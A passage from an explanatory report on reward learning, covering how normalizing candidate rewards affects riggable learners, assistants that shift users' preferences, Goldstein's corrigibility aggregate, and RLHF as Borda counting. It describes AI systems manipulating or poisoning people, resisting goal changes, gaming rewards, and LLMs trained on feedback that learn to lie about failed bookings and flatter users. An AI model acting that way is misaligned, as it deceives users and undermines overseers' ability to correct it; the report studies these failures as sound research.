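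| Wash only, touch no lever | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| Cook, then pull the cooking lever | −0.15 | −0.15 | −0.15 |
| Wash, then pull the washing lever | −0.10 | −1.00 | −0.10 |

The adjustment is an improvement because the added point, which was previously enough to send the robot to the other lever, no longer has any effect. With the rewards as written, washing the floor and pulling the washing lever is now worth exactly as much to the robot as doing both jobs honestly. If that lever were one square closer, the robot would pull it.

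Multiplying the washing reward by ten used to draw the robot towards washing. It now drives the robot to the cooking lever, because the washing reward penalizes each turn of a detour ten times as heavily. The scale still determines which way the robot steers, but now through the penalty for a detour rather than the reward for washing.

### Cake or Death on a common scale

In Cake or Death, the agent can bake one cake or kill three people. The range rule gives 1 to the cake under the Cake reward and 1 to the three deaths under the Death reward. The table compares the value of asking which reward is correct with the value of acting without asking.

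| Answer the agent expects | Asking, as written | Not asking, as written | Asking, range | Not asking, range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either, equally likely | 2 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| "Cake" | 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| "Death" | 3 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

Before normalization, the agent avoided the question when it expected the answer "cake". Under all three rules, it asks regardless of the answer it expects. With only two options, the variance rule and the Borda score assign 1 to each candidate's favourite option and −1 to the other, so asking is worth 1 and not asking is worth 0.

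However, the agent no longer has a reason to prefer one person's answer to another's. If a programmer would answer "cake" and a prankster standing closer would answer "death", both answers are worth 1, so the agent asks the prankster because the walk is shorter.

Normalization doesn't fix the naive version of the problem, in which the agent judges its later acts by its present credences. Whichever answer it gets, the agent would do something worth 1 under one candidate and 0 under the other, which is worth 0.5 by its present credences. Not asking is also worth 0.5, so even the slightest inconvenience would deter the agent from asking.

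### When the answer depends on which job is easy

Armstrong's example that mixes values and facts is harder to fix. The agent can make either three of one thing or one of another. Before it acts, it learns which is harder to make, and it would always hear that the harder one is moral.

To apply the range rule beforehand, the designer works out the highest expected reward under each candidate. An agent devoted to cakes would bake three or one, equally often, for an average of 2, and the worst it could do is zero, so one cake counts for half a point. One death counts for the same. If the agent asks, it makes one of the hard thing, for 0.5. If it doesn't ask, it makes three of the easy thing with half its credence in each candidate, for 0.75. It therefore still refuses to ask, although the highest expected score under each candidate is now 1.

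If the answer would instead be that the easy option is moral, asking is worth 1.5, which is more than either peak. A peak is the most the learner can expect if it serves the same candidate in all circumstances. Here the circumstances determine which candidate it serves, so the peaks don't limit what it can gain.

The designer could wait to normalize until the agent has found out which thing is easy. Three of the easy thing and one of the hard thing then both count as 1. Asking is worth 1 and not asking is worth 0.5, so the agent asks. But this is narrow normalization, which can make a person's choices between pairs of options cyclic. In this example, it also makes an agent that never gets to ask value making three of the easy thing and making one of the hard thing equally, at 0.5 each. A trivial extra reward could then lead it to make the hard thing every time. It would average half a cake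 and half a death, whereas making the easy thing every time would average 1.5 of each, three times as much on both candidates.

These faults come from letting the scale vary with the facts. The designer can instead fix the scale and let only the zero points vary, setting each candidate's zero at the most the agent could achieve on it once the facts are known. In the original units, an agent that asks and makes one of the hard thing loses nothing. An agent that makes three of the easy thing without asking falls one unit short on the hard candidate, an average loss of 0.5, so the agent asks. If it can't ask, it makes the easy thing, because that loses 0.5 on average and making the hard thing would lose 1.5.

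The same adjustment works for the chess player that swaps its rewards and then loses on purpose. Suppose it wins half its games when it tries. The most it can expect is then 0.5 from the reward for winning and 1 from the reward for losing. Subtracting each maximum from its reward makes playing to win and playing to lose both worth 0, so the player gains nothing by swapping.

This works only if the agent can't influence the facts that fix the zero points. A fair coin toss meets that condition, but the number of cakes the agent can bake may well not.

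### The parents again

In Armstrong and colleagues' gridworld, each run lasts at most ten turns, and each turn subtracts 0.1 points from the total. A learner that wanders for all ten turns gets −1 on either reward. The best possible total is 9.9 for the banker reward and 0.9 for the doctor reward. To apply the range rule, we add 1 to each total and divide by 10.9 for banker and by 1.9 for doctor.

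Each entry below gives a plan's value to the standard learner, first with the rewards as Armstrong and colleagues wrote them and then after range normalization. A learner that asks neither parent takes the money.

| What the parents would answer | Ask the mother | Ask the father | Ask neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | 9.5 → 0.963 | 0.7 → 0.895 | 4.9 → 0.737 |
| Mother "doctor", father "banker" | 0.5 → 0.789 | 9.7 → 0.982 | 4.9 → 0.737 |
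| Both "doctor" | 0.5 → 0.789 | 0.7 → 0.895 | 4.9 → 0.737 |
| All four combinations equally likely | 5.0 → 0.876 | 5.2 → 0.938 | 4.9 → 0.737 |

Normalization changes the learner's choice only when both parents would say "doctor". In that case, the learner previously avoided the parents and took the money, but with normalization it asks the father and fetches the stethoscope. Fetching the stethoscope is right, but asking wastes two turns because the answer was already known.

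When the parents disagree, the learner still goes to whichever parent will say "banker". If that is the mother, it still makes the needless trip to her, even though the father is closer. This is because each extra turn reduces the normalized doctor reward by 0.1/1.9, or about 0.053, but the normalized banker reward by only 0.1/10.9, or about 0.009. Four wasted turns as a banker therefore lose less normalized reward than two as a doctor.

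When all four combinations are equally likely, the learner still asks the nearer parent. If the mother is the real authority, the learner's true average reward on the normalized scale is about 0.577, whereas asking her would have given 0.876.

Much of this depends on the ten-turn limit, because the limit determines the worst possible total. If a run could last a hundred turns, the worst total would be −10, and the divisors would be 19.9 and 10.9. With the mother saying "banker" and the father "doctor", asking the mother would then be worth 0.980 and asking the father 0.982, so the learner would become a doctor. The choice switches from banker to doctor when the limit reaches 81 turns, even though the learner never intends to take that many.

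Setting each reward function's peak to zero without rescaling avoids this oddity. The learner then loses 0.4 by asking the mother, 0.2 by asking the father and 0.5 by asking neither, whatever the parents would say. So it always asks the father, and it is right only if the father is right.

### Why a rescaling leaves the process riggable

A change of units doesn't affect the credences. Armstrong and colleagues point out more generally that a riggable process stays riggable under any reversible relabelling that preserves mixtures. If two policies lead to different expected mixtures before the relabelling, they also do afterwards, because a reversible relabelling can't turn two different mixtures into the same one.

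With two candidates, a normalization is a relabelling of this kind unless it makes them identical. With three or more, it may not preserve mixtures, and then it can do harm. Suppose the robot can cook, wash or idle, and the candidates are a cooking reward, a washing reward and half of each added together. The owner will answer "cook" or "wash" with equal probability, while a neighbour will always answer "half of each". Asking either person gives the same expected mixture, so the process is unriggable. If each job is worth 1 on its own reward, asking the owner is worth 1 and asking the neighbour is worth 0.5.

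The third candidate reward function gives 0.5 for either job and 0 for idling, so the range rule doubles it. Asking the neighbour is now worth 1 as well, so the robot will ask the neighbour if the neighbour is nearer, even though it learns nothing about which job the owner wants. The expected mixture after asking the neighbour is twice what it is after asking the owner, so normalization has made an unriggable process riggable.

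### From zero points to compensation

In the tables for the household robot and the gridworld, each peak is the most the learner could achieve from the start of the run. A learner that wastes time or ruins something falls short of the peaks and loses points. A designer might prefer to recalculate the peaks after every action, since what the learner can still achieve keeps changing.

Suppose the household robot burns the pizzas and only then becomes certain that its owner wanted cooking. Recalculating the peaks lowers the zero point for cooking to the most a robot with no pizzas can achieve, so the robot loses nothing by burning them. It gains nothing by steering, but it also has no reason to do anything useful before its reward is settled.

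Compensation subtracts one term and adds another. The subtracted term moves the new reward's zero point to the agent's current prospects. The added term makes the agent care about the old reward until the change, because any damage to that reward reduces the compensation. Armstrong (2017), in *Indifference and compensatory rewards*, uses the same sum to explain why Q-learning-type learners need no compensation for interruptions. An interruption changes the policy but not the reward, and these learners' value estimates don't depend on the policy, so the two terms cancel.

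In the gridworld, a compensated learner that visits the father gets what it could still have earned from his square with its original, undecided reward. That is 4.7 points, from taking the money two turns late. Visiting the mother is worth 4.5 points, and going straight to the money is worth 4.9. These values don't depend on what the parents would say, so the learner has no reason to prefer one answer to another. It also has no reason to ask, so it takes the money even when both parents would have said "doctor".

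Equal peaks give the learner an incentive to become certain of any candidate, and compensation removes its incentive to learn the truth. No constant attached to a candidate can avoid both problems, because an honest answer and a pulled lever can lead to the same final credences and therefore the same constant. To treat them differently, the designer has to specify which histories count as honest learning, and this is a choice about the learning process.

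### Options that move the scale

If the learner can change the list of options from which a rule computes its scale, it has another way to raise its score. Suppose two candidates are equally likely, and each gives 1 to its own favourite and 0 to the other's. Under the range rule, the mixed value is 0.5. If the learner builds a device that would be worth −9 to candidate 1 and 0 to candidate 2, candidate 1's values for the two original options become 1 and 0.9, as in the earlier example with a third option. The learner can then choose candidate 2's favourite and score (0.9 + 1)/2 = 0.95, without learning anything or using the device. By making the device's value to candidate 1 low enough, it could bring its score as close to 1 as it liked.

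The variance rule also lets the learner gain by adding bad options. Suppose the two favourites are at first the only options. With the average at zero, each candidate assigns 1 to its own favourite and −1 to the other, so the mixed value is 0. If the learner adds 99 options that each candidate rates as low as the other candidate's favourite, each candidate assigns 10 to its own favourite and −0.1 to the other, and the mixed value rises to 4.95. Under the Borda score, each new option that both candidates rank last adds a point to every other option. Giving the options sizes that sum to 1, as MacAskill and colleagues do, at least keeps every score below 1.

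A commenter on *Intertheoretic utility comparison* warned that any rule that depends on listing the possible actions or policies may be "exploitable by adversarial enumeration". One defence is to fix the list before the learner acts. If the list contains every policy the learner could follow, it already includes building the device and setting it off, so building the device doesn't change the range. But the terrible outcome then widens the range from the start, as the hundred-turn limit did in the gridworld.

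The list also has to remain complete. Suppose a designer normalizes the household rewards when the robot can cook two pizzas or clean one floor, so that two cooked pizzas are worth 1 and a clean floor is worth 1. The robot later discovers how to open the freezer and finds eighteen more pizzas. On the original scale the cooking peak is now 10, so the robot gains by pulling the cooking lever. If the designer normalizes again, the peaks are equal once more, but each pizza is worth a tenth of what it was, even though the owner's preferences haven't changed.

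## When the human's own preferences can be changed, 2022 to 2026

Uninfluenceable learning relies on facts that the learner can't change. But an assistant that talks to someone every day can change what that person wants, as Alice's assistant changed her wish to eat well.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Carroll and colleagues model changing preferences by giving the person a cognitive state, which covers anything that affects her judgments, including her beliefs and moods. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, and the assistant's actions can move the person from one state to another. Each reward function scores every action, including actions taken while she is in a different state, so the designer has to choose which state's scores count.

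In the paper's main example, an assistant decides at each step whether to show Bob conspiracy theories. If it does, he is a conspiracy theorist at the next step. If it does nothing, he returns to his natural state.

| | Show theories | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | −100 | 10 |
| Influenced Bob | 100 | −100 |

Suppose the assistant adds up Bob's judgment of each step at the time it happens. Over H steps, doing nothing earns 10H points. Showing him theories at every step loses 100 points on the first step and earns 100 on each later one, totaling 100(H − 2). The assistant therefore leaves him alone if there are two steps (20 points to 0) but turns him into a conspiracy theorist if there are three (100 to 30). Natural Bob would object to this even for the times when he would be enjoying the theories.

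Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives a designer might choose. The table also includes their example of Derek, whose greatest ambition is to be a poet. His assistant could motivate him to become one, but he would then dislike being one. Bob starts in his natural state, and the assistant plans at least three steps ahead unless its objective is myopic.

| Objective | Whose judgment counts | Bob | Derek |
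|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Shows theories | Leaves him alone |
| Final reward | The person's at the end, applied to everything | Shows theories | Encourages him until the last step |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start, applied to everything | Does nothing | Encourages him |
| Natural shifts | What the person would have thought at each moment without the assistant | Does nothing | Encourages him |
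| Constrained real-time | The person's at each moment, but the assistant may not alter how they develop | Does nothing | Leaves him alone |
| Myopic | The person's now, for the next step only | Does nothing | Encourages him |
| Privileged | That of one cognitive state picked by the designer | Depends on the pick | Depends on the pick |
| ParetoUD | Every cognitive state's, each with a veto | Does nothing | Leaves him alone |

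Final reward gives the assistant the most freedom. Influencing Bob is worthwhile even over a single step, because the influenced Bob gives that step 100 points. Carroll and colleagues argue that standard training on human ratings resembles this objective, since people rate an answer after reading it, when it may already have swayed them.

Optimizing the initial reward looks safer, but an assistant that first meets Bob when he is a conspiracy theorist will keep him that way. If he drifts back to his natural state, the assistant pulls him away again. The assistant also makes Derek a poet because the earlier Derek wanted that, no matter how unhappy the later Derek is.

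ParetoUD accepts a plan only if it scores at least as high as doing nothing under every reward function the person could come to have. It then discards any plan if another accepted plan scores higher under at least one of those functions and no lower under the rest. This requires no common scale, because scores are compared only within each reward function. But for Bob and Derek, the only plan left is to do nothing. Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives either risk unwanted influence or are too cautious to be practical.

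Changing how far ahead the assistant plans doesn't solve the problem. In simple cases with two reward functions and a one-way change from the first to the second, a real-time assistant that plans far enough ahead will provably bring the change about if the long-run average reward after it is higher than any average available without it. Planning only one step ahead can also cause harm. A recommender that does this serves clickbait, which pleases users now and leaves them disillusioned later.

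### Normalizing one person's successive rewards

That theorem compares averages taken under two reward functions, so whether it applies depends on their scales. Under the range rule, natural Bob gives 1 to doing nothing and 0 to showing theories, and influenced Bob does the reverse. Over H steps, doing nothing then earns H and showing theories earns H − 1, so the real-time assistant leaves Bob alone however far ahead it plans.

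Normalization seems to succeed here, but the result depends on Bob's initial beliefs. If he is already a conspiracy theorist, continuing earns H and stopping earns H − 1, so the assistant keeps feeding him theories. Under the final-reward objective, both plans earn H, so any trivial side benefit could determine what Bob comes to believe.

Carroll and colleagues also describe Diana, who is tired and scrolling on the couch. Her AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out, which she doesn't want. Once energized, she wants the nudges, even for times when she is tired. Her numbers are the same as Bob's, so someone who thinks the assistant should nudge Diana but leave Bob alone can't get both results from any normalization or other formula that uses only these numbers. Designers could distinguish the two cases with a richer description, but Carroll and colleagues doubt that they could elicit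 everything relevant.

Normalization can also remove something that matters. Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, which gives him a score of −1. He always drinks one unit less than he aims for. If the assistant frightens him about dehydration, he aims for three and drinks two. The original Charlie would score two units at 0, but the anxious Charlie scores them at −5, so a real-time assistant does not frighten him.

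If missing his target by one unit always lowers Charlie's score by one point, his anxiety accounts for the other four. He loses those four points however much he drinks, so they are a constant in the reward function he has when anxious. Setting each function's zero at its peak removes that constant. Charlie then scores −1 whether or not he is anxious, and the assistant has no reason to avoid frightening him. The zero point was only a convention when the functions were rival guesses about one unchanging owner, but when a person passes through several states, it may reflect how bad one of them feels.

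People disagree about whether such comparisons between a person's different selves make sense, and Carroll and colleagues take no position. They also point out that the selves could exaggerate. Natural Bob might raise his penalty for influence until the assistant left him alone, and influenced Bob could respond by raising his own numbers, without end. The range rule would stop this escalation, but it would not establish which Bob should judge.

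*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), a study of people whose moral preferences shifted over time, suggests that how an AI should respond depends on why the preferences changed. If later answers reflect well-formed preferences, the AI should follow them. If the preferences are still unformed, it should keep asking. If people stopped considering all the information in front of them, there is a case for ignoring the change. The scores don't show which of these happened. Similarly, *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that satisfaction doesn't show whether a system respects people's agency or shapes what they want.

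### Goldstein's aggregate

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) that someone whose choice will change her values should maximize a weighted average of her present and future utilities. Goldstein's *Aggregating Utilities for Corrigible AI [Feedback Draft]* applies this proposal to AI and aims to design a system that lets people change its goals.

In his example, an AI has made 500 paperclips, each worth one point under its utility function. It can keep its goal and make 500 more, or let researchers switch its goal to staples and make 500 of those, each worth ten points under the new utility function.

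| Choice | Present utility | Future utility | Equal-weight average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep paperclips | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Switch to staples | 500 | 5,000 | 2,750 |

An AI that used only its present utilities would refuse to switch. Goldstein's AI accepts because the new function gives more points, and it would just as readily accept a function that gave ten points per paperclip. As Goldstein recognizes, it would therefore try to rewrite its own utility function or manipulate the researchers into doing so. An assistant that took its utility function from its owner would have the same motive to manipulate the owner.

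Goldstein calls such generosity sweetening, and one of his remedies is to penalize it. Pettigrew had already suggested giving less weight to future selves whose values differ more from those of the present self. In the example, the AI is indifferent about switching if the staple function gets a weight of 1/9, since 8/9 × 500 + 1/9 × 5,000 = 1,000. If the function gave a hundred points per staple, the weight would have to be 1/99 for the AI to remain indifferent.

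These weights have the same weakness as a fixed shutdown reward. If the AI discovers that it could make 1,000 staples, switching is worth about 1,556 at a weight of 1/9, and the AI again gains by manipulating the human. If it could make only 400, switching is worth about 889, and the AI resists the switch. The designer has to keep recalculating the weights, as with compensation.

Range normalization would remove sweetening altogether, because one point per staple and ten points per staple become the same function. But it would also remove the AI's willingness to change its goal, which depends on the same generous scale that gives it an incentive to manipulate people. Keeping the paperclip goal would score 1 on both the present and the future function, for an average of 1. Switching would score 0 on the present function and 1 on the future one, for an average of 0.5.

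Goldstein's other remedy is to penalize effort. The AI uses the aggregate only to judge actions that take little effort, perhaps measured by computation, and judges all others by its present utilities. It therefore accepts a new goal when offered one, because accepting is easy, but its present utilities count against a long campaign to obtain the offer.

This fails if the AI can change its own goals with little effort. Goldstein also worries about small, easy actions that each make a sweeter function slightly more likely, and relies on the sweetening penalty to make them not worth taking. In the comments, he admits that his ideas for measuring effort are sketchy. Computation seems a poor measure for a chatbot in particular, since a flattering reply takes no more computation than an honest one.

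### Several people and several assistants

An assistant may also gain by manipulating the person another assistant serves. *On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios* (Ward, 2022) gives an example with two people who each have an AI assistant. The assistants make two types of vaccine, and the people may want them in different proportions. Each assistant learns what to make by listening to both people. One assistant can poison the other assistant's human, who then says nothing, so the other assistant never learns what that person wants.

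Ward proposes training assistants to assume that all humans have similar reward functions, which he calls the shared value prior. With this prior, another person's statement gives an assistant evidence about its own human's reward function, and poisoning that person would destroy the evidence. The assistant will still poison them if controlling the statement is worth more to it than the evidence.

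He also proves that if a manipulator can make a person behave in any way at all, and chooses the behaviour without regard to what she wants, then nobody can learn anything about her preferences by watching her. An assistant that wants to learn from her would therefore have a reason not to manipulate her. The theorem doesn't rely on the shared value prior.

The researcher Rohin Shah objected that this protection is temporary. Once the assistant has learned all it can about its own human, it gains nothing from the other person's honest answer and has an incentive to manipulate again. Ward had already listed this drawback, and had noted that people's values might differ and that the assistant might interrogate the other person for information. He replied that it might help to keep the assistant uncertain for longer, for instance by modelling preferences as changing over time.

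### Training on simulated approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether language models learn to influence the people who rate them. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Llama-3-8B-Instruct also played the users, though in one setting another model, GPT-4o-mini, gave the ratings. The conversations began from about 128,000 different prompts in four settings:

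- Therapy: users wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and rewarded encouragement. The model learned to encourage them.
- Politics: users revealed their opinions in their questions. The model learned to agree, however extreme they were.
- Advice: users were unsure whether to try something harmful, and those who did so had a good experience and gave higher ratings. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users went ahead.
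- Booking: the booking tool failed, but users couldn't see this. The model learned to say that it had made the booking, or to talk them out of the trip.

The therapy and politics models mostly pandered to users' existing wishes. The other two sometimes changed what users wanted, which is the kind of steering this report is about. Changing what users want can make them easier to satisfy, as when someone who needed a ticket to New York no longer wants to go.

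The team also ran a version of the therapy setting in which only 2 percent of users rewarded harmful answers. The model learned to recognize those users from context and behaved properly with everyone else. It scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

The remedies worked only partly. Safety examples did little in the therapy setting, even when they made up as much as 75 percent of the training data. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations often helped, but in the booking setting it replaced lies about bookings with subtler attempts to discourage travel. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that training models to tell the truth can similarly reward deception that is harder to detect. It adds that training for users' wellbeing means choosing between what they want now and what they say they want after reflection,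 so the designer again faces Carroll's question.

Williams and colleagues didn't test real users, and they call their advice setting unrealistic. *PRISM-X* (2026) compared real and simulated users and found that the simulated ones were more sycophantic, more like one another, and different in how their feedback changed over a conversation. The percentages are therefore weak evidence of how often a deployed model would behave this way. The result about the 2 percent is harder to dismiss, because it requires only that a few real users reward such answers.

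### Evidence from real users, 2025 and 2026

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Some expert testers had felt that something was off, but the company released the update because users in a small trial seemed to like the model.

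In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributes the model's sycophancy to too much emphasis on short-term feedback and promises to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help when the harm eventually makes users unhappy, as clickbait does, but it wouldn't have helped Alice, whose assistant made her satisfied in the long term by changing what she wanted.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used an automated system to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that a conversation might distort the user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. The most common severe problem, a risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk of any of these distortions got more approval than average. Approval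 was also above average when users had visibly adopted false beliefs, but well below average when they had acted against their own values, often because they already regretted it.

The team then tested whether a preference model, which predicts human ratings and supplies the reward in training, would favour disempowering answers. They had Claude Opus 4.5 write 3,600 conversations that might elicit such answers and kept the 360 most likely to do so. They sampled 32 answers to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and used the preference model to select among them. The share of disempowering answers selected changed little as the number of answers to choose from grew. This preference model therefore doesn't strongly encourage undue influence, despite what the raw ratings might suggest, but it doesn't prevent it either. The ratings can't show what users would have thought of a different answer, and a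 study of single conversations would miss changes in users' values over months.

Experiments can show more directly that an AI changes people. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) tested deliberate influence, meant to make people's answers fit the assumptions of the program learning from them. Both training people and rewording the question shifted the preferences they expressed, and the training led to better-aligned reward functions. This influence may be harmless, since it aims to change how people report their preferences rather than what they want.

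*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports studies run between January and April 2026, in which participants used versions of GPT-4o that differed in how much they flattered. The studies found the effect named in the title, and it grew over time. A person who comes to find friends tiring has a new reason to prefer the chatbot, and an assistant judged by her current satisfaction would get credit for that preference.

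*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) considers the same process across a whole society, where widespread use of AI might gradually make people more willing to let it act on its own. Three of Carroll's objectives compare the assistant's effects with what would have happened without it. That comparison gets harder as fewer people have preferences that AI has not already influenced.

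## Normalization inside trained systems, 2021 to 2026

To build a normalization into a trained system, a programmer has to specify every step of the computation, which a philosopher can leave out when recommending one. In the 2021 conference paper *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman built two rules for combining moral theories into reinforcement learners and compared the results. Developers of language models also combine many people's values into one reward function, usually without deliberately choosing a rule.

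### Two voting rules on a grid

Ecoffet and Lehman's agent moves around a small grid while a runaway trolley heads for between 1 and 10 people. The agent can divert the trolley towards one bystander by standing on a switch. A utilitarian theory subtracts a point for each person harmed. A deontological theory, which judges acts by rules, subtracts a point only if the agent diverts the trolley.

With equal credences and five people on the track, an agent that adds up the raw values diverts the trolley, because diverting gains four points on the first theory and loses only one on the second. If the second theory's units were changed so that diverting lost ten points instead, the agent would do nothing.

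Nash voting avoids this by giving each theory the same budget of votes for the whole run. At every step, a theory can spend votes for or against each action. The agent multiplies each theory's votes by its credence in that theory and takes the action with the highest total. A separate neural network casts each theory's votes, and the networks learn by competing with each other.

The alternative would be to give more credible theories bigger budgets, but then the result could depend on how finely somebody divides the theories. If n votes cost n², a theory with a budget of 0.4 buys 0.63 votes and loses to one with a budget of 0.6, which buys 0.77. But if somebody splits the losing theory into two variants that agree about trolleys, each with a budget of 0.2, the variants together buy 0.89 votes and win.

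Variance voting doesn't let a theory vote tactically. Write Qᵢ(s, a) for the total that theory i can expect if the agent takes action a in situation s and then follows its usual policy, and μᵢ(s) for the average of these values over the available actions. The agent takes the action with the highest

Σᵢ pᵢ (Qᵢ(s, a) − μᵢ(s)) / σᵢ

where σᵢ² is the variance of theory i's values across actions, averaged over the situations the agent meets.

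| Test | Nash voting | Variance voting |
|---|---|---|
| More people on the track | No effect; the more credible theory wins | Diverts the trolley more readily |
| A compromise between two extremes | Practically never chooses it | Chooses it when the credences are close |
| An extra option that both theories abhor | No effect | Often stops diverting the trolley |
| Training | Often unstable | Mostly stable |

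With only one decision, the number of people at risk does not affect the outcome of Nash voting, because a theory cannot use saved votes later. When the agent had to handle two trolleys in a row, without knowing how many people the second would threaten, the networks saved some votes and the number of people began to affect the outcome.

In the test of compromise, the agent could push a large man in front of the trolley, divert it towards two people, or do nothing. Pushing ranks highest under the utilitarian theory and lowest under the deontological theory. Diverting ranks in the middle under both when X, the number of people in the trolley's path, is above two. Under Nash voting, the more credible theory could always get its top-ranked option. The compromise appeared only when the networks were trained without information about which theory they were competing against.

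Variance voting is sensitive to irrelevant alternatives. Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" option worth −300 on the utilitarian theory and −10 on the deontological one. A rough estimate, treating the whole run as a single choice, is that this option raises the credence in utilitarianism an agent needs to divert a trolley from ten people from about 37 percent to about 78 percent. Ignoring options that every theory rejects would stop helping if the agent gave any credence to a third theory that favoured doomsday.

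Ecoffet and Lehman suspect, but do not prove, that Nash voting satisfies independence but can choose an action even when every theory prefers another. They also suggest, but did not test, that a theory might gain under Nash voting by leading the agent into situations where the other theories have a lot at stake, so that those theories use up their budgets.

### A scale that moves with the policy

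Cotton-Barratt and colleagues based their broad normalization on a fundamental prior, so that a person's actions could not change the exchange rate between her theories. Ecoffet and Lehman instead average over the situations that the agent's own policy leads to, and they construct a case where this keeps training from ever settling.

Suppose an agent gives two theories equal credence and comes to a fork. Each theory assigns 100 points to its own branch and 0 to the other. Each branch leads to another choice, with 20 points at stake under the theory that favours that branch and 4 under the other. If the agent takes theory 2's branch, the variance averaged over the two choices is 1,300 for theory 2 and 1,252 for theory 1. The rule divides each theory's values by their standard deviation, so theory 1 now has slightly more weight and the agent switches to theory 1's branch. The variances are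 reversed there, so the agent switches back.

The agent takes the scale as given whenever it chooses an action, so it is not steering. The designer also fixes the credences. Ecoffet and Lehman call letting the agent revise its own credences from experience an ambitious direction for future research. An agent that did this could start to steer.

Another of their tests shows why the values must reflect what the agent will actually do. To push the large man, the agent must first lie to a guard. Q-learning values each action as if the best action will come next, so the utilitarian theory votes for the lie as a step towards the push. The deontological theory then outvotes the utilitarian one on the push itself, so the agent lies but doesn't push. This is worse than doing nothing under the deontological theory and no better under the utilitarian one. Ecoffet and Lehman therefore used a form of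 Sarsa, which doesn't rely on this assumption about the next action. The same assumption keeps Q-learning from learning to avoid interruptions.

### Borda scores from pooled comparisons

Chatbot developers often have no numerical values to normalize. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, raters typically see two answers to a prompt and pick the better one. The developers fit a reward model to these choices and train the chatbot to score highly on it. They usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which a rater picks answer A over answer B with probability F(r(A) − r(B)), where r is an answer's reward and F(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

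The reward model gives each answer a single reward, although raters disagree. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't an input to the reward model, such as who the rater is. They prove that with hidden context, the standard method ranks answers by their Borda scores.

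The proof is short. Let P(A, C) be the share of raters who pick A over C, and count A against itself as one half. At the best fit, the slope of the error is zero for every reward, which means that for every answer A

Σ_C F(r(A) − r(C)) = Σ_C P(A, C)

The right-hand side is A's Borda score, up to scale and zero point. The left-hand side is the same increasing function of r(A) for every answer, so an answer with a higher Borda score must have a higher reward.

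The table is based on an example from the paper, with three groups of raters.

| | Share of raters | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value to group 1 | 60% | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| Value to group 2 | 30% | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Value to group 3 | 10% | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Average value | | 6 | 2.8 | 2 |
| Borda score | | 0.4 | 0.6 | −1.0 |
| Fitted reward | | 1.03 | 1.17 | 0 |

A has the highest average value and beats each of the other answers by 60 percent to 40, but B gets the highest reward. A chatbot that maximizes this reward will give answer B.

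The theorem assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair of answers, and a reward model flexible enough to give any answer any reward. Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that, except for some unusual distributions, the ranking agrees with the average values if raters' deviations from the average are independent across answers and follow the same distribution for every answer.

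No other method of learning from comparisons could always recover the average values. Suppose everyone values A at 0, while half the raters value B at 3 and half at −1. B is better on average, but the raters split evenly between A and B. If half instead valued B at 1 and half at −3, B would be worse on average, but the raters would still split evenly.

Pooling comparisons therefore puts raters on a common scale by rank, as MacAskill proposed for moral theories that don't assign numerical values to options. He chose the Borda score for its properties, but developers get it as a by-product of pooling.

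The hidden context can also be the objective behind each label. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on a mix of comparisons, half labeled for helpfulness and half for harmlessness, without telling the models which were which. They tested the models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A model trained only on harmlessness preferred the harmful answer on 3.7 percent of these prompts, one trained only on helpfulness on 52.4 percent, and one trained on both on 25.1 percent. Their remedy is to estimate a range of possible values for each answer and judge it by the low end of that range. The better of two versions reduced the rate to 13.4 percent, while accuracy in judging helpfulness fell only from 68.2 to 66.2 percent.

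### Raters who want to move the result

Raters can exploit the Borda score in the same way that voters can. In the example, group 1 wants A and gets B. If slightly more than a sixth of the group falsely claims to prefer C to B, B's score falls below 0.4 and A wins, without anyone lying about A. Here the lie raises the average value from 2.8 to 6, but the tactic doesn't guarantee an increase.

Methods that learn each rater's reward function separately have the same weakness. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) give an example with two answers described by two features, with A at (½, ½) and B at (¾, 0). One rater values only the first feature and the other only the second. The total value is 1 for A and ¾ for B, so a method that adds up the raters' values picks A. If the first rater pretends to dislike the second feature as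 much as she likes the first, A's total falls to ½ and the method picks B, which is worth ¾ to her instead of ½.

A single rater can also ruin the result for everyone else by pretending to care intensely about a feature that nobody values and that is found only in the answer she slightly prefers. With three or more raters, range normalization over the two answers would stop this particular trick.

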